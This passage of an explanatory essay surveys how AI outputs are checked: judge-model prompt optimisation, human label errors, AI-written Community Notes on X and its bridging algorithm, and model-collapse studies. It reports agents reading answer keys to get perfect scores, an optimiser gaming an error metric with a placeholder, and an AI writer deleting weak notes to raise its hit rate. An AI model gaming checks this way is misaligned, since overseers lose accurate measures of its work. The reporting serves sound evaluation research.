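The same thing happens when developers automatically improve a model's instructions rather than its weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems in which one model rewrote another's instructions to raise a score. Some agents got perfect scores by reading answer keys left in their working environment, when their true success rate was 68 percent.

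In an early prototype, one model rated code from 1 to 5, and another optimised its instructions to reduce the error, measured as the average distance from expert ratings. The optimising model replaced the instructions with a meaningless placeholder. The rating model then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for everything. Since 3 was fairly close to the experts' average, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the placeholder.

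Wahi's remedy is more mechanical checking. In the redesigned system, a model can advise on a change, but if a fixed rule rejects the change, that rejection is final. The test set also includes cases that no honest agent could pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. The failures Wahi describes are evidence against bad checks, and his experience with the redesign gives some support to the view that the results of good mechanical checks should be final. This evidence comes from one engineer's systems, with test suites of 9 to 100 cases.

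### Are human labels any better?

People who hold the second view often point out that human judgments, the usual alternative, contain many errors too. In 2021 Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels in the test sets of several of the field's best-known datasets. Even a small share of wrong labels matters when good models have nearly the same scores. If 3 labels in 100 are wrong, a perfect model scores 97, and a model that scores 98 must have reproduced at least one of the mistakes.

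Wrong labels do more damage when software optimises against them. Wahi's contract reviewers marked clauses as acceptable or not, but the software that loaded their decisions reversed some of them. The optimiser then deleted correct compliance rules from the instructions to match one wrong label. Because the reviewers didn't make the error, the case is weak evidence about human judgment, but it shows the danger of treating a label as beyond question because a person supplied it.

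Human raters also disagree with each other. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, cite two earlier studies in which people comparing pairs of answers agreed 66 and 63 percent of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50 percent if there were no ties. Feng and colleagues also tested whether raters still prefer the same answer when the order of the pair is reversed. On complex tasks, human verdicts failed this test for about 33 percent of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, leading models of 2025, failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

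These figures don't establish that the models judged better, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. To support their measure, Feng and colleagues showed that it correlates at about 0.8 to 0.9 with scores on two established benchmarks. At least one of those benchmarks uses human labels as its standard, so the case for doing without human labels still depends partly on them.

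Disagreement doesn't always mean that someone is wrong, either. Two people who prefer different essays may both be reporting their preferences accurately, and there may be no further fact about which essay is better. The argument works better against labels that are meant to record facts. Even there, it supports measuring how often the labels are right, whether people or models made them, and perhaps paying someone to go and look at the field of wheat.

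### Claims without a mechanical check

Some checks are neither formal nor human. OSVerify uses language models to look for mistakes in mathematical papers, and *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) notes that the system used no formal proof checker in its trials on research papers. OSVerify found substantial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that OpenAI's own review had missed these mistakes and that experts confirmed them, although the preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

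In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro corrected it, ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times and reported no problems. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. An expert can check a reported mistake by looking at the line in question, but a clean report gives the expert no particular line to examine. Here, three clean reports were weak evidence that the proof was correct.

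Mathematics suits this view because its results can often be checked without outside evidence. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, lists several ways to do this: comparing a counterexample with the stated assumptions, rerunning a computation, or inspecting the decisive steps of a proof. Most of what people ask chatbots about is different. For example, a program can't tell from the sentence "the minister resigned yesterday" alone whether the minister resigned.

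A program can partly check a quotation by searching for it in a transcript, as long as the transcript is genuine and complete. But a match doesn't show whether the speaker was joking or quoting an opponent.

Rules that stand in for meaning can reject correct outputs and accept wrong ones. One of Wahi's checks compared the passage a model extracted from a contract with the passage a reviewer had marked. It divided the number of different words the passages shared by the total number of different words in the two, and required a score of at least 0.5. Correct extractions failed when they left out standard legal wording. The same rule could pass a serious error. If a clause has 20 different words and the model adds "not", the score is 20/21, or about 0.95.

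Judging whether a summary is fair is even harder, because readers may disagree about what it should have included. A program could apply a fairness checklist, but people would have to write the checklist and decide whether summaries that satisfy it are fair. A reliabilist can accept any method with a good enough record on such questions, including a model judge. To establish that record, someone has to compare the method's verdicts with the documents and events themselves, and for now people do most of that work.

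## The view that machines should draft and people decide

People who hold the third view accept models writing text, as long as a person decides what to accept. The largest trial of this arrangement is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, that correct posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A formula combines their ratings, and only notes that pass appear under the post for everyone. Since September 2025 X has also accepted notes from AI programs, but it still takes ratings only from people.

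### The proposal

Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Three of them worked on Community Notes at X. In their view, readers trust a note because people with different opinions approved it, so it matters much less who wrote the draft. Researching a claim and summarising the sources neutrally takes a volunteer a long time, but a model can do it in moments, even for obscure false claims that no volunteer would get round to.

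Li and colleagues still want people to write notes. They think people are better at breaking news, at niche subjects, and at guessing how readers will take a post. People can also notice topics that the programs don't cover. Notes from people and programs go into one pool, where raters judge them by the same standard.

The ratings could also be used to train the models, a method Li and colleagues call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would predict how raters with different outlooks would judge a draft, and the predicted overall score would be the reward.

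Proponents of this view acknowledge several risks. A model trained to win approval may learn to write notes that persuade without being accurate, and a more capable one could assemble respectable-looking evidence for almost any claim. Volunteers may lose interest in writing if programs produce most of the notes, and the notes may converge on the same bland, inoffensive style. Programs can also write far more notes than people have time to rate.

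### How ratings become a decision

In the early version, Twitter showed a note if at least 84 percent of its raters found it helpful, so a group of like-minded raters could get a note shown alone. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the company replaced this rule on 28 February 2022 with a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

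Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how it works. The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is raters' general tendency to say "helpful", and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is compared with others. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ. If fᵤ and fₙ have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The note's own score, iₙ, is the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.

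The software searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the past ratings, without anyone entering a rater's politics. Raters who keep disagreeing end up with viewpoint numbers of opposite sign. A note is shown if its score is at least 0.40 and marked unhelpful if its score is −0.08 or less. Notes with scores in between wait for more ratings.

Suppose μ is 0.2 and ten raters of average leniency (iᵤ = 0) look at a note. Nine have viewpoint +1 and find it helpful, while the tenth has viewpoint −1 and doesn't. The old rule would have shown this note, since 90 percent approved. Under the new rule, the nine ratings fit if 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1, and the tenth fits if 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0. Solving these gives a slant (fₙ) of 0.5 and a score (iₙ) of only 0.3, so the note stays hidden. If the tenth rater had also found it helpful, the slant would be 0 and the score 0.8, well above the threshold.

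If all ten raters have viewpoint +1, the software can't distinguish a good note from a slanted one by their ratings alone, because any score and slant that add up to 0.8 fit equally well. To choose between these fits, it penalizes large values, five times more heavily for the score than for the slant. This puts the score at about 0.13 and the slant at about 0.67, so the note has to wait for a rating from someone with the opposite viewpoint.

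The change seems to have helped. In a Twitter survey of 7,387 users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22 percent for notes chosen by the 84 percent rule. A later survey found a 26 percent reduction for the bridging method. Bertani and colleagues had ten outside evaluators judge 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

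The algorithm is blunt in some ways. X describes each rater's viewpoint with a single number, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, so "people who usually disagree" means people on opposite sides of one dividing line, which in practice is roughly the line between left and right. The 2022 version also drops raters who often disagree with the eventual verdict. But after adjusting for viewpoint, the model gives all the remaining raters equal influence, as Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, so a rater who opened every source counts as much as one who skimmed the note.

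### How a program becomes a writer

Anyone can build an AI writer for Community Notes, but it must pass an entry test. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system, describe the test in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It uses the AI writer's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95 percent must have links that open, and at least 98 percent must pass a classifier that looks for abuse. Another model estimates whether raters would find the notes helpful. These checks don't establish that the linked page supports the note, so raters have to check that.

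A program that qualifies gets a daily quota of notes based on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that X shows minus the number that raters reject, divided by its total number of notes. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. The programs choose from lists of posts that users have requested notes on or questioned in other ways, such as by asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true.

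### Whether raters prefer AI notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched the web and X for evidence about each post, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether to write a note. It declined 29 percent of the posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone and another 7 percent for lack of evidence. The system published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The comparison used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

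X showed 13.07 percent of the program's notes and 18.02 percent of the human ones, but people could write a note as soon as they saw a post, whereas the program had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. Early notes are visible for longer and collect more ratings. The median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for AI notes. The algorithm's penalty pulls every score towards zero, and a note with few ratings has less evidence to offset this.

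To get a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and reran the algorithm. The AI notes now had the higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. On these ratings, 2.40 percent of the AI notes and 1.89 percent of the human notes would have been shown, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both shares are low because this method leaves only about eight ratings per note.

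Raters seem to like the AI notes slightly better. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71 percent of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8 percent of cases and the human note in 13.2 percent. In one version of the analysis, the AI notes' advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. X labels AI notes as AI-written, so some of these differences may reflect what people think of AI.

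The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports a much bigger lead for the programs. The US think tank analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. X showed 18.0 percent of the AI notes and 8.9 percent of the human notes. Among notes that raters had judged helpful or unhelpful, 88.8 percent of the AI notes were judged helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of the human notes.

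The two studies' findings on display rates differ largely because their human notes cover different kinds of posts. R Street's are on any post that a volunteer chose to write about, including posts the volunteer thought were accurate. Li and Bakker's are on posts that users had flagged and a program had judged worth a note. On those posts, 18.02 percent of human notes were shown, about twice the rate R Street found for human notes in general. Much of the gap in R Street's display rates is therefore probably due to the posts rather than the writing.

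The 88.8 percent figure is also weak because it leaves out the notes that never got a verdict, which are the great majority, and because a writer can improve it by withdrawing notes that are about to fail. X's own AI writer now does this, checking the ratings on its notes every minute and deleting notes that look unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

### Who writes the notes now

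In well under a year, AI accounts went from writing a small share of the fact-checking notes shown on X to writing just over half. In November 2025, the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) counted eight AI accounts that wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to the news site Indicator, which described the people behind them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

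Li and colleagues had hoped for an open contest between many writers, but later figures suggest that X itself is now the biggest writer of notes. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer, a system their own team built and operates through several accounts, wrote 52 percent of the notes shown between 2 and 29 June 2026. It has no special access, and its notes go through the same ratings as everyone else's.

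The programs have mostly added to what people were doing. Together, people and programs had 86 percent more notes shown per day in September 2026 than a year earlier. In June, 42 percent of the posts with a published note had only AI proposals, and 30 percent had only human proposals. R Street found that the monthly number of human notes stayed fairly steady up to March, although Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk* had reported in October 2025 that the number of people writing them was mostly falling.

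People approve every note that appears, but models now make most of the earlier decisions. The largest list of candidate posts in June contained 682,889. One model discarded 83 percent of them as unlikely to end up with a published note. Two versions of Grok tried to write notes on the rest and sometimes declined, and other models rejected most of the drafts. The system submitted notes on 8,981 of these posts, and X showed notes on 946. Raters can't overrule a model's decision not to propose a note, though some discarded posts were reconsidered when more users questioned them, and volunteers could always write notes on them.

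### Agreement and accuracy

The most serious objection is that the formula measures whether people agree that a note is helpful, not whether it is true. Left-leaning and right-leaning raters can share a misconception about nutrition, for example, and the algorithm would count their agreement in a note's favor. New contributors also earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus, so they have a reason to predict that consensus instead of checking the source.

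There is some direct evidence that human notes are accurate. According to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), medical professionals rated 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 98 percent of them accurate. But that was before X allowed AI writers, and a careful volunteer can find plenty of published research on COVID-19.

The evidence for AI notes is indirect. Li and Bakker compared the reasons raters gave for marking down AI and human notes on the same posts. Raters chose "incorrect" in an average of 24.0 percent of cases for AI notes and 22.6 percent for human notes, which is not a detectable difference. These figures reflect the raters' opinions, and the raters may not have looked anything up.

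Raters have clearly stopped some false AI notes. In October 2025 MSNBC posted a video of large crowds at a protest in Boston, and an AI writer proposed a note saying the footage was from 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that it was new. The note never passed, and raters also stopped AI notes that called President Trump a private citizen during his second term. The Boston note did damage anyway, because contributors can see notes that are still being rated. Someone took a screenshot, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the false claim in a post he later deleted.

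Obvious errors like these are the easy ones to catch. Li and colleagues worried about notes that are wrong and convincing, and the conditions for producing them now exist. One of the two models that write for the Community Writer was further trained on what raters found helpful in the past, and a separate model rejects drafts that raters are unlikely to approve. As with answer keys and program tests, a model trained against an imperfect check can learn to exploit its gaps. If raters tend to approve notes that sound neutral and cite a well-known outlet, the model will learn to write such notes whether or not the outlet supports them. Miller and colleagues evaluate their system by ratings, views and speed, none of which would show whether the cited sources support the notes. Having experts check a sample of recent AI notes, as the medical professionals did for the older ones, would be a much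 better test.

The raters' most common complaint about AI notes is that nobody needed the note. R Street found this reason in 50.6 percent of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, against 42.4 percent for human notes. On Li and Bakker's shared posts the gap was wider, at 36.6 percent against 25.7 percent. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. This is perhaps the best argument for leaving the decision to people. Sources don't show whether a joke needs correcting, and even good models misjudge it fairly often.

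The formula also rejects notes that are true. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, describes influencers claiming that officials were rigging the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, but none of the notes that volunteers and programs proposed passed. When a false story spread that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, writers proposed more than a hundred notes on the most popular posts. About 2 percent had passed when DiResta checked.

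This is expected under the bridging rule, because a fact that one side dislikes won't get support from both. Readers therefore have little reason to believe a post just because it has no note, especially on a partisan subject, although a note is some reason to doubt a post.

The quotas make this worse, because a program that writes about contested subjects has a lower hit rate and may lose part of its allowance. DiResta's bot was meant to cover elections, but it has started writing about health to keep its hit rate up. Its note on the causes of body odour did well, but its notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe got a hostile reception.

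### Notes without a verdict

Most notes never get a decision. In R Street's data, 79.5 percent of human notes and 71.5 percent of AI notes were still waiting for more ratings. Some had plenty of ratings, but from only one side, and many others had too few. Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of the undecided notes in June had fewer than the ten ratings that a note in effect needs to be shown. Even successful notes tend to be late. Bertani and colleagues put the average delay at 26 hours after the post, which typically gets half its reposts within about six hours.

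Notes that nobody reviews are more a practical problem than a problem of principle for the view that people should decide. If nobody looks at a note, no person has decided anything about it, and X doesn't show it. This default protects readers from false notes but also deprives them of true ones.

Using each writer's past success rate, R Street estimates that about 6,193 of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings would have passed if enough people had rated them. This estimate is probably too high, because volunteers choose what to rate and, as Miller and colleagues observe, can skip notes they don't find helpful. The skipped notes are therefore likely to be worse, on average, than the rated ones.

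Programs that write notes give raters more to review, but they can also use raters' time more efficiently. R Street calculates that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human notes. In June the Community Writer wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes but received only 22 percent of the ratings, partly because it deletes its weak notes early.

X has also tried having people and models work on the same note. Since February 2026, experienced contributors have been able to request a "collaborative note", which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined all 19,146 versions written up to 5 May. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, and the biggest improvements came when someone challenged the draft's main claim. Grok was much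 more likely to adopt factual corrections than opinions about policy. Yet X showed collaborative notes less often than notes by people or programs working alone, apparently mainly because too few people took part. Most collaborative notes were on posts with no other notes, which may also have made raters harder to find.

R Street proposes letting models rate notes as well, with less weight than people, to sort the queue. People would still decide if the model ratings only determined which notes they saw first. But if those ratings counted towards the score, they could determine whether a note appears, which would be closer to the view that any reliable check will do. Li and colleagues suggest a more cautious kind of help, in which one model writes the case against a note, another writes the case for it, and the human rater judges between them.

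### What the writers depend on

AI writers also rely on people to identify posts to check, because they work from lists of posts that users have questioned. In June, even the largest list covered only 73.4 percent of the posts on which a human note succeeded. A volunteer who knows a subject can spot a false claim that nobody else has questioned and that a program limited to these lists would miss.

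The delay this causes has shrunk since Li and Bakker's study. Posts in the largest list were typically about three hours old, while those in the smallest, which requires more requests, were about ten hours old. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer's came first 60 percent of the time. Timing counted against the AI notes in the winter but may now favour them, so newer comparisons of display rates need to correct for it in the other direction.

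The facts in the notes come from people too. Reuters appeared in 7.7 percent of Li and Bakker's AI notes and 1.6 percent of the human ones, while the fact-checking site Snopes appeared in 3.9 percent and 0.7 percent. Human writers cited posts on X far more often. The programs' sources also scored somewhat higher on published ratings of news outlets' reliability, which is a point in the programs' favour, but it means that an AI note is usually a quick way to bring a journalist's work to more readers.

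DiResta ran into this limit with her election bot. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often reply to rumours on social media pages that the bot can't read. It then has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere. On election day, when rumours spread fastest, the officials who know what happened are busy running the election.

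## What happens to models trained on generated text, with and without checking

Training has a slower version of the problem that DiResta's election bot had. As models write more of the text online, new models learn less from people who saw or measured something. The loss of accuracy or variety that can follow is called *model collapse*, and it is the basis for the best-known scientific argument that developers need human writing.

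### How refitting loses information

The effect appears even without language. You can see it by drawing 100 numbers from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and fitting a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. You then draw 100 numbers from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, and repeat.

The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean, and a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With n numbers, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n times the previous round's variance. For 100 numbers the factor is 0.99 per round, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the original.

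Most runs do worse than this average. The variance also rises or falls at random each round, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. A 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the starting value. A few lucky runs pull the average up, while the median run keeps only about 13 percent of the original variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that a single run is what matters in practice, because developers can't afford to train many sequences of models and average them.

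Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance keeps the average variance across runs from shrinking, but the variance in the median run still falls to about 36 percent of its starting value. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with this correction, the variance eventually goes to zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts, since each sample shifts it at random and nothing pulls it back.

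When models train on generated text, rare cases disappear first. In Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, the researcher Leqi Liu gives the example of hairless cats. Suppose 1 cat in 100 is hairless and a program learns about cats from 100 random descriptions. The chance that none of them mentions a hairless cat is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, and the program copies the proportions it saw, it will never describe a hairless cat, and neither will any program that learns only from its output. A kind that makes up 30 percent of cats has practically no chance of disappearing in one round.

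The bell curve behaves similarly. At the start, about 1 number in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37 percent of its original value, only about 1 in 1,000 lies that far out, assuming the mean hasn't moved. The share within one original standard deviation has risen from 68 to 90 percent, so someone who looks at a few typical outputs may not notice any problem.

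In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the number of rounds before only one kind of item remains grows in proportion to the sample size. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing that sort of collapse. But if a fact appears exactly once in a dataset, and the next dataset is a random sample of the same size, the fact has about a 37 percent chance of dropping out, however large the dataset is. Many of the birthdays discussed earlier are facts of this kind.

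### The experiment on Wikipedia articles

Shumailov's team tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then predicted the 64 tokens after each block, and they trained the next model on these predictions. They continued to generation 9 and repeated the experiment five times.

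They measured performance by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average training penalty per token, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations did worse, although they still learned part of the task. The paper describes the drop in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points or that it rose from 20 to 28. Schaeffer and colleagues read the charts in an earlier version as showing that perplexity rose, then fell partway back to a plateau 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's.

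In one example, the first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled but relevant sentences about architecture. The generation 5 model listed languages, and the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. On average, the later models generated more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability. They also generated some text that it would never have produced, so they were both losing variety and adding errors.

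In another version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues added a random 10 percent of the original data in every generation, and performance fell only slightly. They also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the extra training may explain part of the result.

The experiment was a harsh test in one respect, because the models generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences instead of sampling at random. This favours common phrasing from the first generation, before any errors build up.

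Some later experiments exaggerated collapse by reusing the same random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices, in every generation. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, fine-tuned StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text for three generations and measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. That share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when they reused the seed. When they changed only the seed in each generation, it ended at 0.95.

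The popular software they used gave every request in a batch the same random draws. If a draw favoured a word at the fifth position, it favoured that word in thousands of unrelated texts. Fine-tuning then made the word more likely, and the same draw favoured it again in the next generation. This probably doesn't explain the jackrabbits, since beam search doesn't normally use random draws. But Liu and Han found that one peer-reviewed study of collapse had sampled identical prompts with a single seed, and its published data contained the sort of repetition they would expect from that.

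With the shared draws removed, five of the eight models tested changed slowly, but three became incoherent within three generations. The incoherent models still scored well on variety, so a count of different phrases is a poor test of quality on its own.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Developers still have the old data after training a model, though proofs are simpler if each round discards it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in each round with adding each new synthetic batch to everything collected before.

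They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several inputs. Let d be the number of quantities to estimate, T the number of data points in each batch, and σ² the variance of the noise. If each batch replaces the previous one, the test error after n rounds is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

If the batches accumulate, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

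The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many rounds there are, because batch i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the first model has an error of 0.1. After 100 rounds of replacement the error is 10, and after 100 rounds of accumulation it is about 0.163. A hundred batches of real data would have reduced it to about 0.001. Accumulation therefore limits the growth in error, but a model trained on the real batch and 99 synthetic ones is still worse than a model trained on the real batch alone.

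Keeping the original data matters, as does the size of the dataset. If researchers discard the original data but let the synthetic dataset grow to the same size, the error in this example reaches about 0.52 after 100 rounds and keeps rising slowly. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, note that statisticians had already warned about part of this problem. An estimate from a fitted model's output has about twice the variance of one from the original data.

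Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models with 9 to 125 million weights. Error on held-out stories rose when they replaced the training stories each round, but stayed level or fell when they kept the old stories and added new ones. When they replaced the stories but let the dataset grow to the same size as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, but more slowly.

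The "real" stories in this experiment came from TinyStories, a dataset that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote at a kindergarten reading level. The experiment is often cited as evidence for keeping human text, but it shows that a fixed starting dataset keeps later models close to that dataset, whether people or models wrote it.

Accumulation worked less well with pictures of faces. The error still rose with each round, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces kept the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but seemed to lose details like glasses and accessories, as we would expect from the cat example.

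On the web, many models learn from each other's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats this as a network, with arrows from each source of data to the models that learn from it. In its mathematical setting, a model collapses if some path leads to it from a model that receives no information from a stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its teacher learns only from stable sources.

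### Small shares and rival definitions

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion about mixing. They also study linear regression, but assume that the synthetic data follow a slightly wrong rule that doesn't improve as the dataset grows. If p is the synthetic share and c² measures how wrong the rule is, the test error for a large dataset of n points is roughly

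σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops improving at p²c². The paper's abstract warns that a synthetic share of 1 percent can cause this, and *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1 percent. The formula gives a floor for any share above zero, so neither figure is a real threshold. The height of the floor matters more, and with c² = 1 it is 0.25 for a half-synthetic dataset, 0.0001 for 1 percent and 0.000001 for 0.1 percent. If σ² is also 1, a developer would need 10,000 data points for each quantity to be estimated before the first term fell to the 1 percent floor.

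In their language experiments, Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on simple stories mixed with stories that another GPT-2 had generated. With moderate amounts of generated text, the models improved more slowly as the dataset grew. The researchers expected the improvement to plateau, but had not seen this in that experiment. When all the training data was generated, larger models did better than smaller ones at first, then worse as the dataset grew.

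These results are compatible with the ones on accumulation. In both, the error stays finite, but more synthetic data doesn't bring it to zero. Gerstgrasser's team considers collapse avoided if the error stays finite, while Dohmatob's team counts the failure to improve as collapse.

Schaeffer's team found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Some define it as a rise in average error, whether any increase, a catastrophic increase or growth without limit. Others define it by changes in the range of outputs, such as shrinking variance, missing rare cases, or new text with no counterpart in the real data. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser's team said the same chart showed that accumulating data avoids collapse.

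Schaeffer's team expects no catastrophic rise in average error, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. The team does expect models to lose rare cases, but can't say how many or how fast. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo had both worked on the accumulation experiments, so this assessment isn't independent, but it fits the evidence, including the faces without glasses.

Average scores can hide such losses. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on professional biographies it had generated. They then measured the gap between men and women in how reliably the model identified their professions. In one version of the experiment, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round, while a general-knowledge score barely moved, from 42.1 to 42.0. Perplexity improved in every round.

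The fall in perplexity is less surprising because Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training data, and generated biographies are easier to predict. General knowledge scores also fell sharply in later rounds, to 32.1 after five. When they generated biographies with a different method, the gap rose in the first two rounds but had nearly returned to its starting point by the fifth. The study therefore gives good reason to track more than one measure, but weaker evidence that bias always grows steadily.

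### How developers use synthetic data in 2026

Developers now use far more synthetic data than they did when Shumailov's team ran its experiment, but they seldom train models repeatedly on unfiltered output. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's software for producing synthetic data and reports that rewritten and expanded web pages commonly contribute tens of billions to trillions of tokens to pre-training. After pre-training, developers use generated instructions, preferences, reasoning steps and records of agents using tools. NVIDIA has used datasets built with the software to train its Nemotron models.

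To produce example database queries, for instance, the software first picks a database layout. A model writes a request and then a query that should answer it. A program checks that the query is valid, a model judge scores it, and the software sets aside the examples that fail. Developers usually look at a small preview before generating the full dataset, though NVIDIA designed the tool for AI agents as well as people.

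Real text still seems to help. Greco and colleagues cite large studies in which rewritten web text reduced the training needed to reach a given loss when developers mixed it with natural text, but not when they used it alone. Claude Opus 5 learned partly from synthetic text and still did well at picking the better response in Hossain's test. So synthetic data doesn't inherently ruin a model, although we can't tell from these results which rare facts or styles a model may have lost.

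Shumailov told Science News that collapse is unlikely to affect users of the big companies' tools, because those companies monitor their data closely. People who train smaller models on whatever text they can find are at greater risk.

### Generated text on the web

Developers control the synthetic data they make themselves, but not the generated text they pick up from the web. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) says that anyone collecting a large crawl has to presume it contains generated text in an unknown proportion. An often-repeated figure comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer's team puts that at a thousandth of all the words people produce. The figure is now old, and it counts words generated rather than words published on web pages.

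SynthSentry is designed to detect generated text in a whole collection rather than in single documents. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models' predictability scores differ for each text. It then calculates how much the collection differs from a sample of text written before chatbots were common.

The method ranked contaminated collections fairly well in small tests on English text, even when the generated text came from kinds of model that the researchers had held out. Setting a cut-off was harder, and a simple one flagged clean collections about four times as often as intended until the team used a more careful statistical method. Legal, medical and programming texts need separate cut-offs because human writing in those fields is also repetitive.

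Generated text is easiest to detect when it is bad. Good generated text keeps a wide vocabulary, so the contamination that developers miss will tend to read well. Removing it might not help much. Myakala and colleagues fine-tuned a model on contaminated data and found no loss of accuracy from the contamination at the scale they tested. They also warn that aggressive filtering can throw out useful human text.

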